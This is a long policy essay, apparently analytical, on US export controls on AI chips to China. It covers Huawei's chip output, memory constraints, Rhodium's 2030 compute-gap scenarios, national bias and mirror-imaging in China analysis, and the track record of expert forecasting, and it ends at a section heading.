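The lack of advanced lithography hurts AI chips more than phone chips. Defects fall fairly evenly across a silicon wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group that models AI computing power, if 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, then at the same defect density only about 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work (0.7^(800/137)). The Huawei phone that surprised Washington in 2023 was therefore weak evidence that SMIC could make large AI chips in volume. Huawei has since shrunk the two main pieces of silicon in its AI chips from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably for this reason.

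Even some opponents of chip bans accept the case for controlling chipmaking machines. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from ITIF, the think tank that Castro heads, calls the chip rules a failure from the first day but praises the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to withhold advanced lithography, because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Smugglers can move chips, and data centres can rent them out. But an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine weighs about 165 tons, and such advanced tools need their makers' staff and spare parts to keep running.

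The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would use Chinese factories' dependence on foreign servicing by forcing allies to stop servicing the controlled machines already installed there. But Goujon and colleagues point out that China could retaliate by withholding tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, which toolmakers also need. A list of ASML's customers does not help predict when China will use these chokepoints.

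### Planning for what a rival could do

Military planners often prepare for what a rival could do, regardless of what it seems to intend, because a government can hide its intentions and change them in a week, while a chip factory takes years to build. This approach suits AI chips because they are general-purpose. A data centre that ranks videos this year could train a military model next year, so even a correct judgement of its owner's aims might soon be out of date.

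Anthropic urged Washington to tighten controls early, arguing that the first nation to develop powerful AI, possibly by 2027, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If so, underestimating China would do much more harm than overestimating it, and a cautious state should choose the stricter rule when in doubt. If the advantage builds up gradually instead, the harms would be closer to equal and the case for caution would be weaker.

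CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has reason to conceal both its weaknesses and its strengths. Its chipmakers can keep their yields secret, and an aluminium smelter's power use could mask a large AI data centre. The United States might not learn of a Chinese breakthrough for a year or two. CSIS presents these as possibilities and gives no evidence of such a site, but they show that planning based on capabilities still requires someone to judge whether Chinese figures are honest.

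Planning by capability also provides no stopping point. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian writes that people in Washington had no clear answer when asked how large a lead over China would be enough. Qian infers from their policies that the answer is "the larger, the better". Qian also thinks Americans misjudge capability by mistaking Chinese targets for achievements and raw resources for usable power. For example, China's abundant electricity cannot make up for its lack of chips.

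Chinese planners can apply the same principle to the United States. BIS can still cut off chips whatever an American president promises, so a cautious government in Beijing would keep building its own. Tang and Tran (2026) observed in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the decision to sell H200s did not appear to be changing China's push for domestic technology. This would be expected if Beijing also plans by capability, although there are other possible explanations.

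### How tightly the limits bind

The most direct evidence is Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia, and that Nvidia's chips will be nearly seven times as powerful on average. In total processing power, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

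Only about 240,000 of those Huawei chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. About 750,000 use a slower type of memory, and about 510,000 use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year, and calculates that Huawei's output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, has begun making a generation of this memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

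Forecasts of Huawei's chip production can be badly wrong without changing the policy conclusion, because Huawei is so far behind Nvidia in total computing power. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published that December by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire took 400,000 as the middle case and 800,000 as a "very aggressive" one. Epoch now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. The official figure was a quarter of that, partly because many of the chips contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. But McGuire had calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

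Chinese developers also describe a shortage. McGuire notes that DeepSeek again named computing power as its biggest constraint in a December 2025 technical paper. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the November 2026 rule on remote access would probably slow the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power.

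Lau had reason not to exaggerate the shortage, because he was speaking to investors, who do not welcome delays, although executives can use a shortage to excuse a late model or support a request for state help. Tencent also said that its cloud business would suffer little, because its models can answer customers' queries on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. The shortage seems to affect training more than everyday use.

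Estimates of national computing power put the United States ahead of China but differ on the margin. Epoch put the American share of the world's AI computing power at 75 per cent in April 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 per cent, or five to one. CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, about three to one before allowing for the better quality of American chips. Goujon and colleagues find that American companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

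The Chinese total is uncertain partly because so much of it is rented. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the rented share at about a fifth, down from the newsletter's April estimate of more than a third. It calculates that rented chips, equal to about 1.2 million H100s, make up a third of the computing power available to China for training its most advanced models. For every ten percentage points of this rented supply that the November rule stops, ChinaTalk expects China's frontier computing power to be set back slightly more than a month by the end of 2028.

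Controls have had a much smaller effect on Chinese models than on Chinese chips. In July 2025 AI Frontiers concluded that they had not seriously slowed improvements in model quality. Goujon and colleagues find that Chinese firms used better algorithms, evasion of the controls and distillation to narrow the gap in model capability, even as the gap in data centres grew. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites such gains to argue that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. The newest evidence partly supports the view that they still are a chokepoint. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the Chinese lag of three to six months could grow to about nine, and that the best Chinese model scores 47 on one broad index against 65 for the American leader. American laboratories have also acted against distillation, so the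 chip rules may not be the only cause of any increase in the lag.

A lead in total computing power may also be the wrong measure. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match its American rivals, and that it could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips. By 2030, CSIS expects a single leading model to need millions of chips, which China would find much harder to assemble. However, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) argues that the total matters, because it expects computing power to drive economic transformation.

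### What strict rules would be worth in 2030

In December 2026, Rhodium Group modelled the compute gap, the ratio of AI computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms, under two American policies. Under the strict policy, Washington enforces its limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Under the looser one, it makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing power through the large American cloud providers. Each policy has two results for 2030, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production. The figures in brackets express each ratio as Chinese computing power per 100 American units.

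| US policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 17 times (6 per 100) | 5 times (20 per 100) |
| Looser rules | 5 times (20 per 100) | 3 times (33 per 100) |

The ratios make strict rules look far more valuable if Chinese industry grows slowly, since the rules then raise the gap from 5 to 17, compared with 3 to 5 if it grows fast. But the bracketed figures imply that China loses a similar amount of computing power either way. If American computing power is the same in all four cases, strict rules deny China about 14 units (70 per cent of what it would otherwise have) when its industry grows slowly and 13 units (40 per cent) when it grows fast. The value of strict rules therefore depends on a forecast about Chinese industry, because faster domestic production makes up for more of what the rules take away.

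The table can also be used for a rough test of Sun's incentive loop, in which tighter controls strengthen the push for domestic chips. If strict rules turned slow growth into fast growth, the United States would end up with a gap of 5, the same as under looser rules with slow growth. It would gain only a wider gap in the years before that (12 rather than 7 in 2027), and China would have the new factories.

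In a less extreme case, suppose fast growth has a 30 per cent chance under looser rules and a 70 per cent chance under strict ones. China's expected computing power is then about 24 units under looser rules and 16 under strict ones. The backlash cancels about two-fifths of the benefit of strict rules, but they still leave China with a third less computing power. On Rhodium's figures, strict rules never leave China better off in 2030. Those figures leave out lost American sales, Chinese retaliation and what the new factories produce after 2030, which are the drawbacks that critics of the controls stress most.

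Both rows also assume better enforcement than the United States has managed so far. Rhodium treats closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated renting as a condition of either policy, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies.

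Other definitions can produce much larger gaps. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and no one smuggled any. It estimated a ratio of less than 4 if Nvidia could sell China its B30A, a chip based on the newer Blackwell design. These figures cover only one year's new chips, while Rhodium's ratios also count chips from earlier years.

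### Who can forecast Chinese chip output

In Rhodium's August report, Goujon and colleagues calculate that China could make enough processors for anywhere between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Huawei AI chips in 2027. The low figure assumes the worst yields and gives AI chips a quarter of the country's 7-nanometre capacity, with most of the rest going to phone processors. The high figure assumes that half the processors work and that AI chips get half the capacity. Doubling AI chips' share of capacity doubles their output, so yield accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.5. Yield depends on engineering, but Huawei chooses how to divide capacity between phones and AI, under whatever pressure the state applies.

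People who think engineering and factory data are enough can point out that the supply of memory limits the number of finished chips, however many processors SMIC makes. Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 assumes an 18-fold increase in the silicon that China devotes to high-bandwidth memory. Even then, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

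Much of the relevant evidence is also public and can be read without knowing Chinese. Company accounts show that sales by the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36 per cent a year since mid-2024, while the Chinese sales of their five largest foreign competitors have fallen by 3 per cent a year. Huawei plans to get round the lithography limit by stacking processors vertically in its AI chips from 2030, which requires special bonding machines. Besi, the leading maker of one type, reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. An analyst who tracked those sales could anticipate the move to stacking years before the first stacked AI chip.

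The case for area expertise starts with the assumptions in these models. Epoch assumes that Huawei will get 75 per cent of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also cites expectations that this memory will grow from 9 per cent of CXMT's production to more than 30 per cent by 2030. Yet a global shortage has made ordinary memory very profitable for CXMT. Whether the company gives up some of that profit to help Huawei depends on its owners, its new shareholders and the officials who can reward or punish it. Someone who has studied those relationships should be able to forecast CXMT's choice better than a chip engineer.

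Specialists may also be better at discounting official optimism. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* advises taking the prediction seriously. A reader familiar with such meetings would ask what Ren stood to gain from the prediction, and might end up with a lower forecast. Area expertise would then strengthen the case for strict rules.

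Knowledge of Beijing's aims matters for the looser policy too, because approving chip sales gives China computing power only if Beijing lets companies buy the chips. McGuire reasoned that, because China was so short of chips, its refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better ones. Washington then approved the much stronger H200, but Brookings' *Ball game's over* reported in June 2026 that Chinese authorities were still not allowing domestic AI companies to buy the approved chips. Nvidia's later sales show that the refusal was not absolute, but McGuire's inference about China's motive did not hold up well.

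How much cultural and area expertise adds probably depends on the date of the forecast. Until about 2028, high-bandwidth memory is so scarce that Huawei's output stays small almost whatever Beijing decides, and engineers can forecast it without much help. By Epoch's estimate, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory then shrinks from 73 times Huawei's to 11 times. If Huawei also puts less memory in each chip, SMIC's limited capacity could become the main constraint, and the choice between using it for phones or AI chips would matter more. Rhodium's gap of 17 or 5 is for 2030, when Chinese decisions will have had longer to take effect.

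## National bias in analysis, and whether specialists escape it

Factory data and company accounts help an analyst estimate how many chips China can make. They help much less in predicting what Huawei, the Commerce Ministry or a city government will do in three years, so the analyst has to make assumptions about the people involved. In the calculation D − R, a wrong assumption about them does little harm to D but can badly distort R, the Chinese response. Most analysts who advise Washington are American, and their critics say they rely on American assumptions.

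### Four errors

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, gave a standard account of mirror-imaging, the assumption that foreigners reason as one's own side would, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. According to Heuer, many analysts, especially those who knew least about South Africa, dismissed the evidence because the country had no enemy against which it could use a bomb. South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons.

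Ken Booth had already criticized his own field more broadly in *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979). He distinguished the belief that one's own nation is superior from the habit of seeing other nations through one's own frame of reference. An official who feels no contempt for China can still have this habit, and reading more reports will not correct it if the people who write them share it.

In chip policy, the most likely form of this bias is to assume that Beijing, like Washington, cares most about having the best model. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that projecting this fixation onto the Chinese was tempting but mistaken. American companies had meanwhile lost the lead in open models, which anyone can download and run. Even large American firms were using Chinese open models because this let them keep sensitive data on their own servers. An official who judged export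 controls only by the gap between the best models would overlook that loss.

Some projection is still reasonable. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that one's own choice is evidence about other people's. Someone with no idea what share of people would choose an option should guess half. Knowing that they would choose it themselves raises the best guess to two-thirds, or (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) by Laplace's rule. A Chinese chip buyer probably dislikes high prices and late deliveries as much as an American one does, so an analyst who knows nothing else should project rather than guess blindly. The evidence weakens as the other person's situation differs more from one's own, and a Chinese buyer also has to consider what a ministry will say.

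Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) is the classic criticism of the unitary-actor assumption. It explains the Cuban missile crisis three times, treating each government first as one rational mind, then as a set of organisations with routines, and then as officials bargaining with each other. Heuer added that analysts keep making this assumption because people tend to see a foreign government's acts as the result of central planning, and underrate accident and confusion.

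Traders smuggle chips into China, internet companies bought chip models just under the legal limit, and the state and chipmakers both invest in the domestic industry. A typical sentence of this kind attributes all three to China, as ways of protecting its access to chips. An official who took the sentence literally might ask the Commerce Ministry to end smuggling as part of a trade deal, and then treat the next smuggled shipment as bad faith by a ministry that could not have prevented it.

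Some people defend using "China" as shorthand for the country's government and companies. Chinese authorities can compel a company when they want to, as they did with Manus, so Americans have some reason to care whether Alibaba or Google holds a chip, even though both are private firms. Whether the shorthand is safe probably depends on the decision, since a few people in Beijing can block imports of the H200, while dozens of city governments set the value of compute vouchers.

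Explaining everything by culture leads to a different mistake. If national pride or the memory of foreign humiliation makes China pursue self-reliance, it will do so equally under any American rule, and a drafter has no reason to compare a strict rule with a moderate one. Cultural explanations also don't easily account for change, such as the shift towards domestic chips that followed the 2022 rules.

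Predictions based on what particular institutions have done before are sounder than those based on national character, because other people can check the record. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, infers from Beijing's handling of Covid-19 that it would close up and not share what had happened after a serious security incident with a Chinese AI model. She may be wrong, but her argument rests on past official conduct and makes no claim about how Chinese people think.

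Analysts who judge China before describing what it is doing can skew their estimates in either direction. One who starts out hostile may take every new data centre for a military project and ask for a rule too broad to enforce, while one who starts out sympathetic may treat shell companies as ordinary businesses and leave a loophole. Both will find evidence for their views, because Chinese companies and officials behave in many different ways.

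### Fifteen researchers on their own field

In the early 2020s a volunteer group interested in global risks asked fifteen researchers how to study China well. Twelve worked at universities and three at think tanks. Most of the fifteen were in the Netherlands, Denmark and Britain, and one was in the United States. Their subjects included law, history, anthropology, the media and foreign policy.

They named four biases, the first three of which match errors described above. The first is to treat China as a unitary actor, often by tracing every decision to Xi Jinping. The second is to decide whether China is good or bad before looking at the evidence. The third is to attribute behaviour to an unchanging Chinese essence, and one interviewee was tired of student papers that went straight from a Confucian maxim to modern conduct without any data. The fourth is to expect China to repeat European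 and American history, with prosperity leading to interest groups and interest groups to rival parties. This is mirror-imaging applied to a country's development over decades. An analyst with this bias might expect China's AI companies to break with the state as they grew richer, and design controls to reward those that did.

The interviewees disagreed about almost everything else. Some wanted to use the same methods for China as for any other country, and thought research on China suffered from looking only at China. Others thought theories built on election campaigns were useless in a country without them. Most considered Chinese essential for original research, but one thought advanced Chinese was unnecessary, and another thought speaking it was becoming less important. One said that everyone who works on China censors themselves. Another called that exaggerated, because academic journals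 are full of findings that the Communist Party would not want published. A third described the opposite pressure, from a book editor who had wanted a chapter to be more critical of China than its author thought the evidence warranted.

These interviews are weak evidence about chip policy. The interviewers did not ask about export controls. They found most of the researchers through their own contacts, chose the quotations that interested them and did not count how many people held each view. The researchers had spent their careers learning about China and were describing mistakes they mostly saw in others. Interviews also cannot measure how often a mistake occurs or how much worse it makes a forecast. It is more informative that the fifteen researchers disagreed about how much Chinese an analyst needs, even though they came from overlapping circles.

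### Whether export controls count as AI safety

Some supporters of chip controls defend them as AI safety, the effort to prevent AI from causing catastrophes. Zilan Qian objects to this in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply by an American who works on the controls, summarises Qian's argument that Chinese researchers become less willing to cooperate on other safety problems when American colleagues share their work on controls with them or assume they support it. Qian asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help, and quotes the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position.

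Silicon Ranch accepts the anecdotes and reconstructs the researchers' reasoning. They thought everyone should support export controls because everyone wants to avoid human extinction, the spread of powerful AI makes extinction more likely, and the controls slow that spread. This does not follow, because slowing the spread also determines who keeps the technology, and the researchers had unknowingly assumed that it should be the United States and its allies. Silicon Ranch still holds that the controls reduce the danger, regardless of who dislikes them.

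Much of this disagreement is about the word "safety". Qian's complaint is about the effect of an American calling the controls "safety" in front of a Chinese colleague, while Silicon Ranch defends what the controls do, so both could be right. They differ in practice on whether containing China undermines cooperation with it. Silicon Ranch thinks the harm is small because different institutions do the two jobs: the US government and RAND work on controls, while organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, lead the cooperation. This holds only if Chinese officials distinguish between the American institutions. If they assume the United States is a unitary actor, the Commerce Department's actions will damage METR's work with China.

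Silicon Ranch also compares chips to nuclear weapons. It argues that the best policy was to stop other countries from getting the bomb while cooperating with them on reactor safety and waste, and that stopping them without cooperating was still better than cooperation alone. But most countries without the bomb agreed by treaty not to acquire it, in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology and a pledge by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. China has signed no such treaty on chips. Silicon Ranch comes close to offering a similar bargain by suggesting that Washington stop all chip sales but give Chinese companies broad access to monitored American cloud computing. The November 2026 rule instead restricted remote access.

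Other supporters of controls argue that a government that expects to lose a race has more reason to agree to a mutual pause, so the United States should not give up its advantage before negotiating. After the partial lifting of the controls, alesziegler, a pseudonymous forum contributor who is neither Chinese nor American, wrote that the arguments for why this was very bad for humanity made no sense to them, but said they had little confidence in this view.

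The Chinese reaction to American safety advocates is more mixed than Qian's anecdotes imply. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay on the dangers of advanced AI that also treated the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that AI Era, an influential Chinese technology account, summarized the essay faithfully and earnestly the next day and called Amodei "gentle and elegant". But when Amodei urged American laboratories to slow frontier development later that year, the state newspaper China Daily called it a bid for profit. The two outlets have different readers and answer to different people, so neither reaction represents China as a whole. Schaefer thinks Chinese officials take AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

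The word causes trouble in the other direction too. Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the state's version of AI safety serves the Party's political goals and is in key respects unsafe by the standards of freer societies. An American engineer would be in roughly the position Qian describes if a Chinese colleague asked them, in the name of AI safety, to help a chatbot pass the registration tests for forbidden political content.

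### Who benefits from the idea of a race

In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (not Zilan Qian) complains that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. Xiao (2026) regards this as a shift from governing innovation to strategic competition. If no such race exists, American analysts have widely mirror-imaged, or assumed that China shares their aims. A simpler explanation is that some of them, or their employers, benefit from the idea of a race.

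Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that industry lobbying led Washington to see AI as a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when it was considering new rules for his company. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

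Companies have used the idea of an AI race to support opposite policies on chips, Anthropic to tighten the controls and Nvidia to loosen them. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined winning the race as a world that runs on American technology. Since the idea can support either policy, it cannot explain the controls without an account of why one version of it prevailed in 2022 and another in 2025.

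The evidence about China is better than the evidence about motives. The AI Plus plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore paths towards it. The state has not gathered the country's computing power for one large effort. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised a total of about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less money. Some of the restraint may therefore be a result of the controls, in which case an analyst who cites it to show that the controls were unnecessary has the causation partly backwards.

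Transformer discloses its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funded RAND and CSET, the Georgetown research centre where several designers of the 2022 controls had worked. The article's criticism of the belief in a decisive advantage is more credible because that belief spread through those same institutions. The article may be less reliable about companies that oppose AI regulation, since people who fund AI safety work tend to oppose those companies.

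A race could also be real without Beijing intending one, because companies compete regardless of government plans. And an American may care about being first even if nobody in China does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that the more important AI becomes, the more it matters that the free world gets there first, but argues that safety rules would slow America too little to change the result. The stronger objection concerns what the winner would gain. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals can copy an advance, as the Soviet Union did four years after the first American atomic bomb. None of these arguments depends on knowing what people in China think, so correcting mirror-imaging would not settle whether the race matters.

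### Nationality against interest

Nvidia and Anthropic are both American but disagree about chip controls, which is some reason to think that interests matter more than nationality. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation using *GPS-BENCH*, their benchmark for testing whether language models can predict who a policy will affect and how. For a case study of the October 2022 controls, they gave models thirteen roles, including the US and Chinese governments, Nvidia, SMIC, Huawei, the Chinese public, TSMC, Taiwan, India and the European Union. Each role came with a documented record, a list of objectives and red lines, and the events that led up to the controls.

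Over ten rounds, each model chose which of the others to persuade and could then change its position. The two American political roles favored expanding the controls. Chipmakers and laboratories from both countries, the foreign toolmakers, TSMC, the EU and India favored adjusting them. China's government and Taiwan were content to keep them, because the controls justified self-reliance for China and kept Taiwan's factories indispensable. The models rarely changed position, doing so in 1 of 370 opportunities in one version of the experiment and 13 of 390 in another.

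When Le and colleagues let the models propose joint projects, the models again divided along national lines. None of the 77 coalitions they formed paired an American role with a Chinese one, and commercial roles that had agreed about the controls still invested in two competing supply chains. When told to include a rival, the models paired American and Chinese roles in 37 of 72 cases, a difference Le and colleagues attribute to the instruction.

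The experiment is weak evidence about people. The benchmark's standard prompt tells each model to reason "only from your own interests", and the case study also supplied those interests, so the designers largely built in the split by interest. The models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, both came from Chinese companies and were trained on texts written after 2022, so their answers could partly reflect how Nvidia and Beijing had actually reacted. The wider benchmark gives another reason for caution, because a single model that saw all the parties at once predicted who would gain and who would lose better than separate models playing one party each (0.77 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

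A test of national bias would hold interest constant and vary nationality, for example by asking American, Chinese and Brazilian analysts with similar jobs to forecast the same Chinese decisions. Nobody seems to have done this for chip controls. Economists have come closer in other fields. Andreas Fuchs and Kai Gehring (2017) studied nine agencies in six countries that grade how likely governments are to repay their debts. The state of each economy explained most of the differences in ratings. But the agencies rated their home countries higher than the economic data justified, and also favored countries with close economic or cultural ties to home. Geopolitical alignment did not seem to drive the bias.

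Being close to a subject also gives analysts more information about it. Kee-Hong Bae, René Stulz and Hongping Tan (2008) compared financial analysts across 32 countries and found that those who lived in a country forecast its companies' profits more accurately than those who covered them from abroad. If this carries over, an analyst in Shanghai should know more than one in Washington about whether Huawei will favour phones or AI chips, but may also be more generous to Huawei. Profit forecasts are easier to check than chip-policy forecasts, though, because companies publish their profits every year.

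### How well specialists forecast

In the best-known test of expert forecasting, published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as whether a country's military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, and the experts gave each a probability. On average, they did hardly better than someone who gave all three the same probability, and simple statistical rules beat them. Experts who forecast events in their own region did about as well as experts from other fields who just kept up with the news. Both groups beat students who had read a short briefing, so a moderate amount of knowledge helped, but further years of study added little.

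An experiment Heuer described suggests why. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave experienced racing handicappers 5, then 10, 20 and 40 facts about the horses in past races. Their predictions were on average no more accurate with 40 facts than with 5, but their confidence rose at each step.

Tetlock found that experts' forecasting accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they knew. Those who explained events through one big idea forecast less accurately than those who combined several, and they did worst on long-range questions within their own specialty, where they had the most material to defend the idea. A China specialist who attributes everything to the Party's need for control would be at risk of this error, as would a chip engineer who attributes everything to lithography.

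Later research is more favorable to expertise. From 2011 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, a large team of volunteers, in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. The best volunteers were generalists, and about an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly a tenth. The project reported that it had beaten professional analysts with access to secret information, but reviewers later traced much of that margin to the way the project combined its forecasts. In Canada, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from government intelligence reports. They found that the analysts were very accurate and, if anything, too cautious, and that senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing what would happen from what would not.

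These studies are consistent if specialists are good at near-term questions about places they watch every day and poor at predicting where a country will be in ten years. Designing chip controls requires both kinds of forecast. Canadian analysts did well on questions like whether Beijing will extend a two-month suspension, while Rhodium's range for 2030 depends on the kind of question that Tetlock's experts got wrong.

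Tournaments also do not test a large part of a specialist's work, because the organisers write the questions. A good generalist can sensibly estimate the probability that the Yizhuang zone will raise its voucher rate, once someone has explained that the zone exists, that it has vouchers and that the rate might matter. A drafter without specialists would not know to ask about the rate. The case for area expertise may therefore rest more on finding the possible responses to a rule than on judging how likely each one is, and Tetlock's results are little evidence against that case.

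Messingschlager's *Lost in translation* draws a related distinction between competence (data and language) and expertise (context and judgement). Western governments have plenty of competence, with more than sixty analysts brought together in the State Department's China House alone. He thinks they still misread Beijing because officials work to short deadlines, risk their careers by dissenting and cannot see each other's classified material. He recommends having outside academics regularly argue against the official view. He studies the history of China expertise and advises German federal institutions, so he would benefit from this, but his explanation of why in-house analysts err does not depend on how well outsiders forecast.

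### Access, sympathy and predictions of collapse

Outside specialists depend on China for research access in ways that officials do not. In a survey of more than 500 China scholars by Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex (2020), about 9 per cent said that Chinese authorities had invited them to "take tea", a euphemism for a warning or an interrogation, within the past ten years. Of those who worked in archives, 26 per cent reported being refused access, and 5 per cent of all researchers reported trouble getting a visa. These experiences are uncommon, but they can lead even scholars who have not had them to avoid a subject. Messingschlager adds that critical scholars often lose their field sites, and that Beijing sanctioned MERICS.

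Research on chip policy probably suffers less from this than research on Tibet or Xinjiang, since much of the evidence is in company filings and subsidy notices that anyone can download. However, Scott Singer, then director of the Oxford China Policy Lab, told Lawfare's podcast that unreliable government data were one of the main difficulties of research on Chinese policy. A specialist who has learned which figures to distrust is useful here, but will find it harder to replace those figures after losing contacts who could supply better ones.

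Long acquaintance with a country can turn into sympathy for its government. The American journalist Edgar Snow had lived in China, spoke Chinese and knew Mao Zedong. He toured the country in 1960, during a famine that killed tens of millions, and reported in a 1962 book that he had looked for starving people and found none. His access was better than almost any other American's, but it came from the officials who had the most reason to hide the famine.

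Specialists have also erred towards hostility. Gordon Chang, a lawyer who had worked in China and Hong Kong for many years, predicted in *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001) that the Communist Party would fall within a decade. When it did not, he extended his prediction by a year. David Shambaugh, one of the most respected American scholars of the Party, wrote in 2015 that the endgame of its rule had begun. Both men knew China well, but an official who believed either of them would have expected R to be small, because a collapsing state would be unlikely to build a chip industry.

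Being Chinese does not guarantee a sound reading of China either. In 2023 many Western safety researchers welcomed a Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein (2023) replied that none of the optimists understood China well, that the guideline was public relations and that nobody in China was talking about it. A reader objected that Lao Mein had offered almost no evidence, such as links to Chinese newspapers. Lao Mein may have been right about the guideline, but the assessment proved a poor guide to where China was heading, because in February 2025 China set up a body that the Carnegie Endowment describes as its self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

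Lao Mein would have made a better forecast by reading what Chinese scientists had published than by relying on an impression of what people were talking about. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that people who do not read Chinese sometimes assume that China has no debate about AI risk. It profiles three senior figures who had spoken about the risks, including the heads of state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai.

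Specialists who avoid all these mistakes still disagree about the controls. The Asia Society's China centre published both the criticism of the race and *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, which defends the chip restrictions and criticises the Trump administration's loosening of them. The critics judge the controls by the gap between American and Chinese models, which they put at two or three months. Expertise on China gives neither side an advantage in deciding whether to use that measure or the computing power behind the models.

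## How well officials predicted Beijing's reactions

BIS explains its rules but does not publish forecasts of how Chinese ministries will respond to them. The nearest substitute is what American officials said publicly when they tightened or loosened a control, although they were also promoting the policy. Comparing those statements with what happened next gives a rough test of whether drafters need to know China. Officials were mostly wrong in three episodes where the result depended on a decision in Beijing, and mostly right in a fourth, where it depended on what Chinese factories could make without foreign machines.

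### The H20 and the word "addicted"

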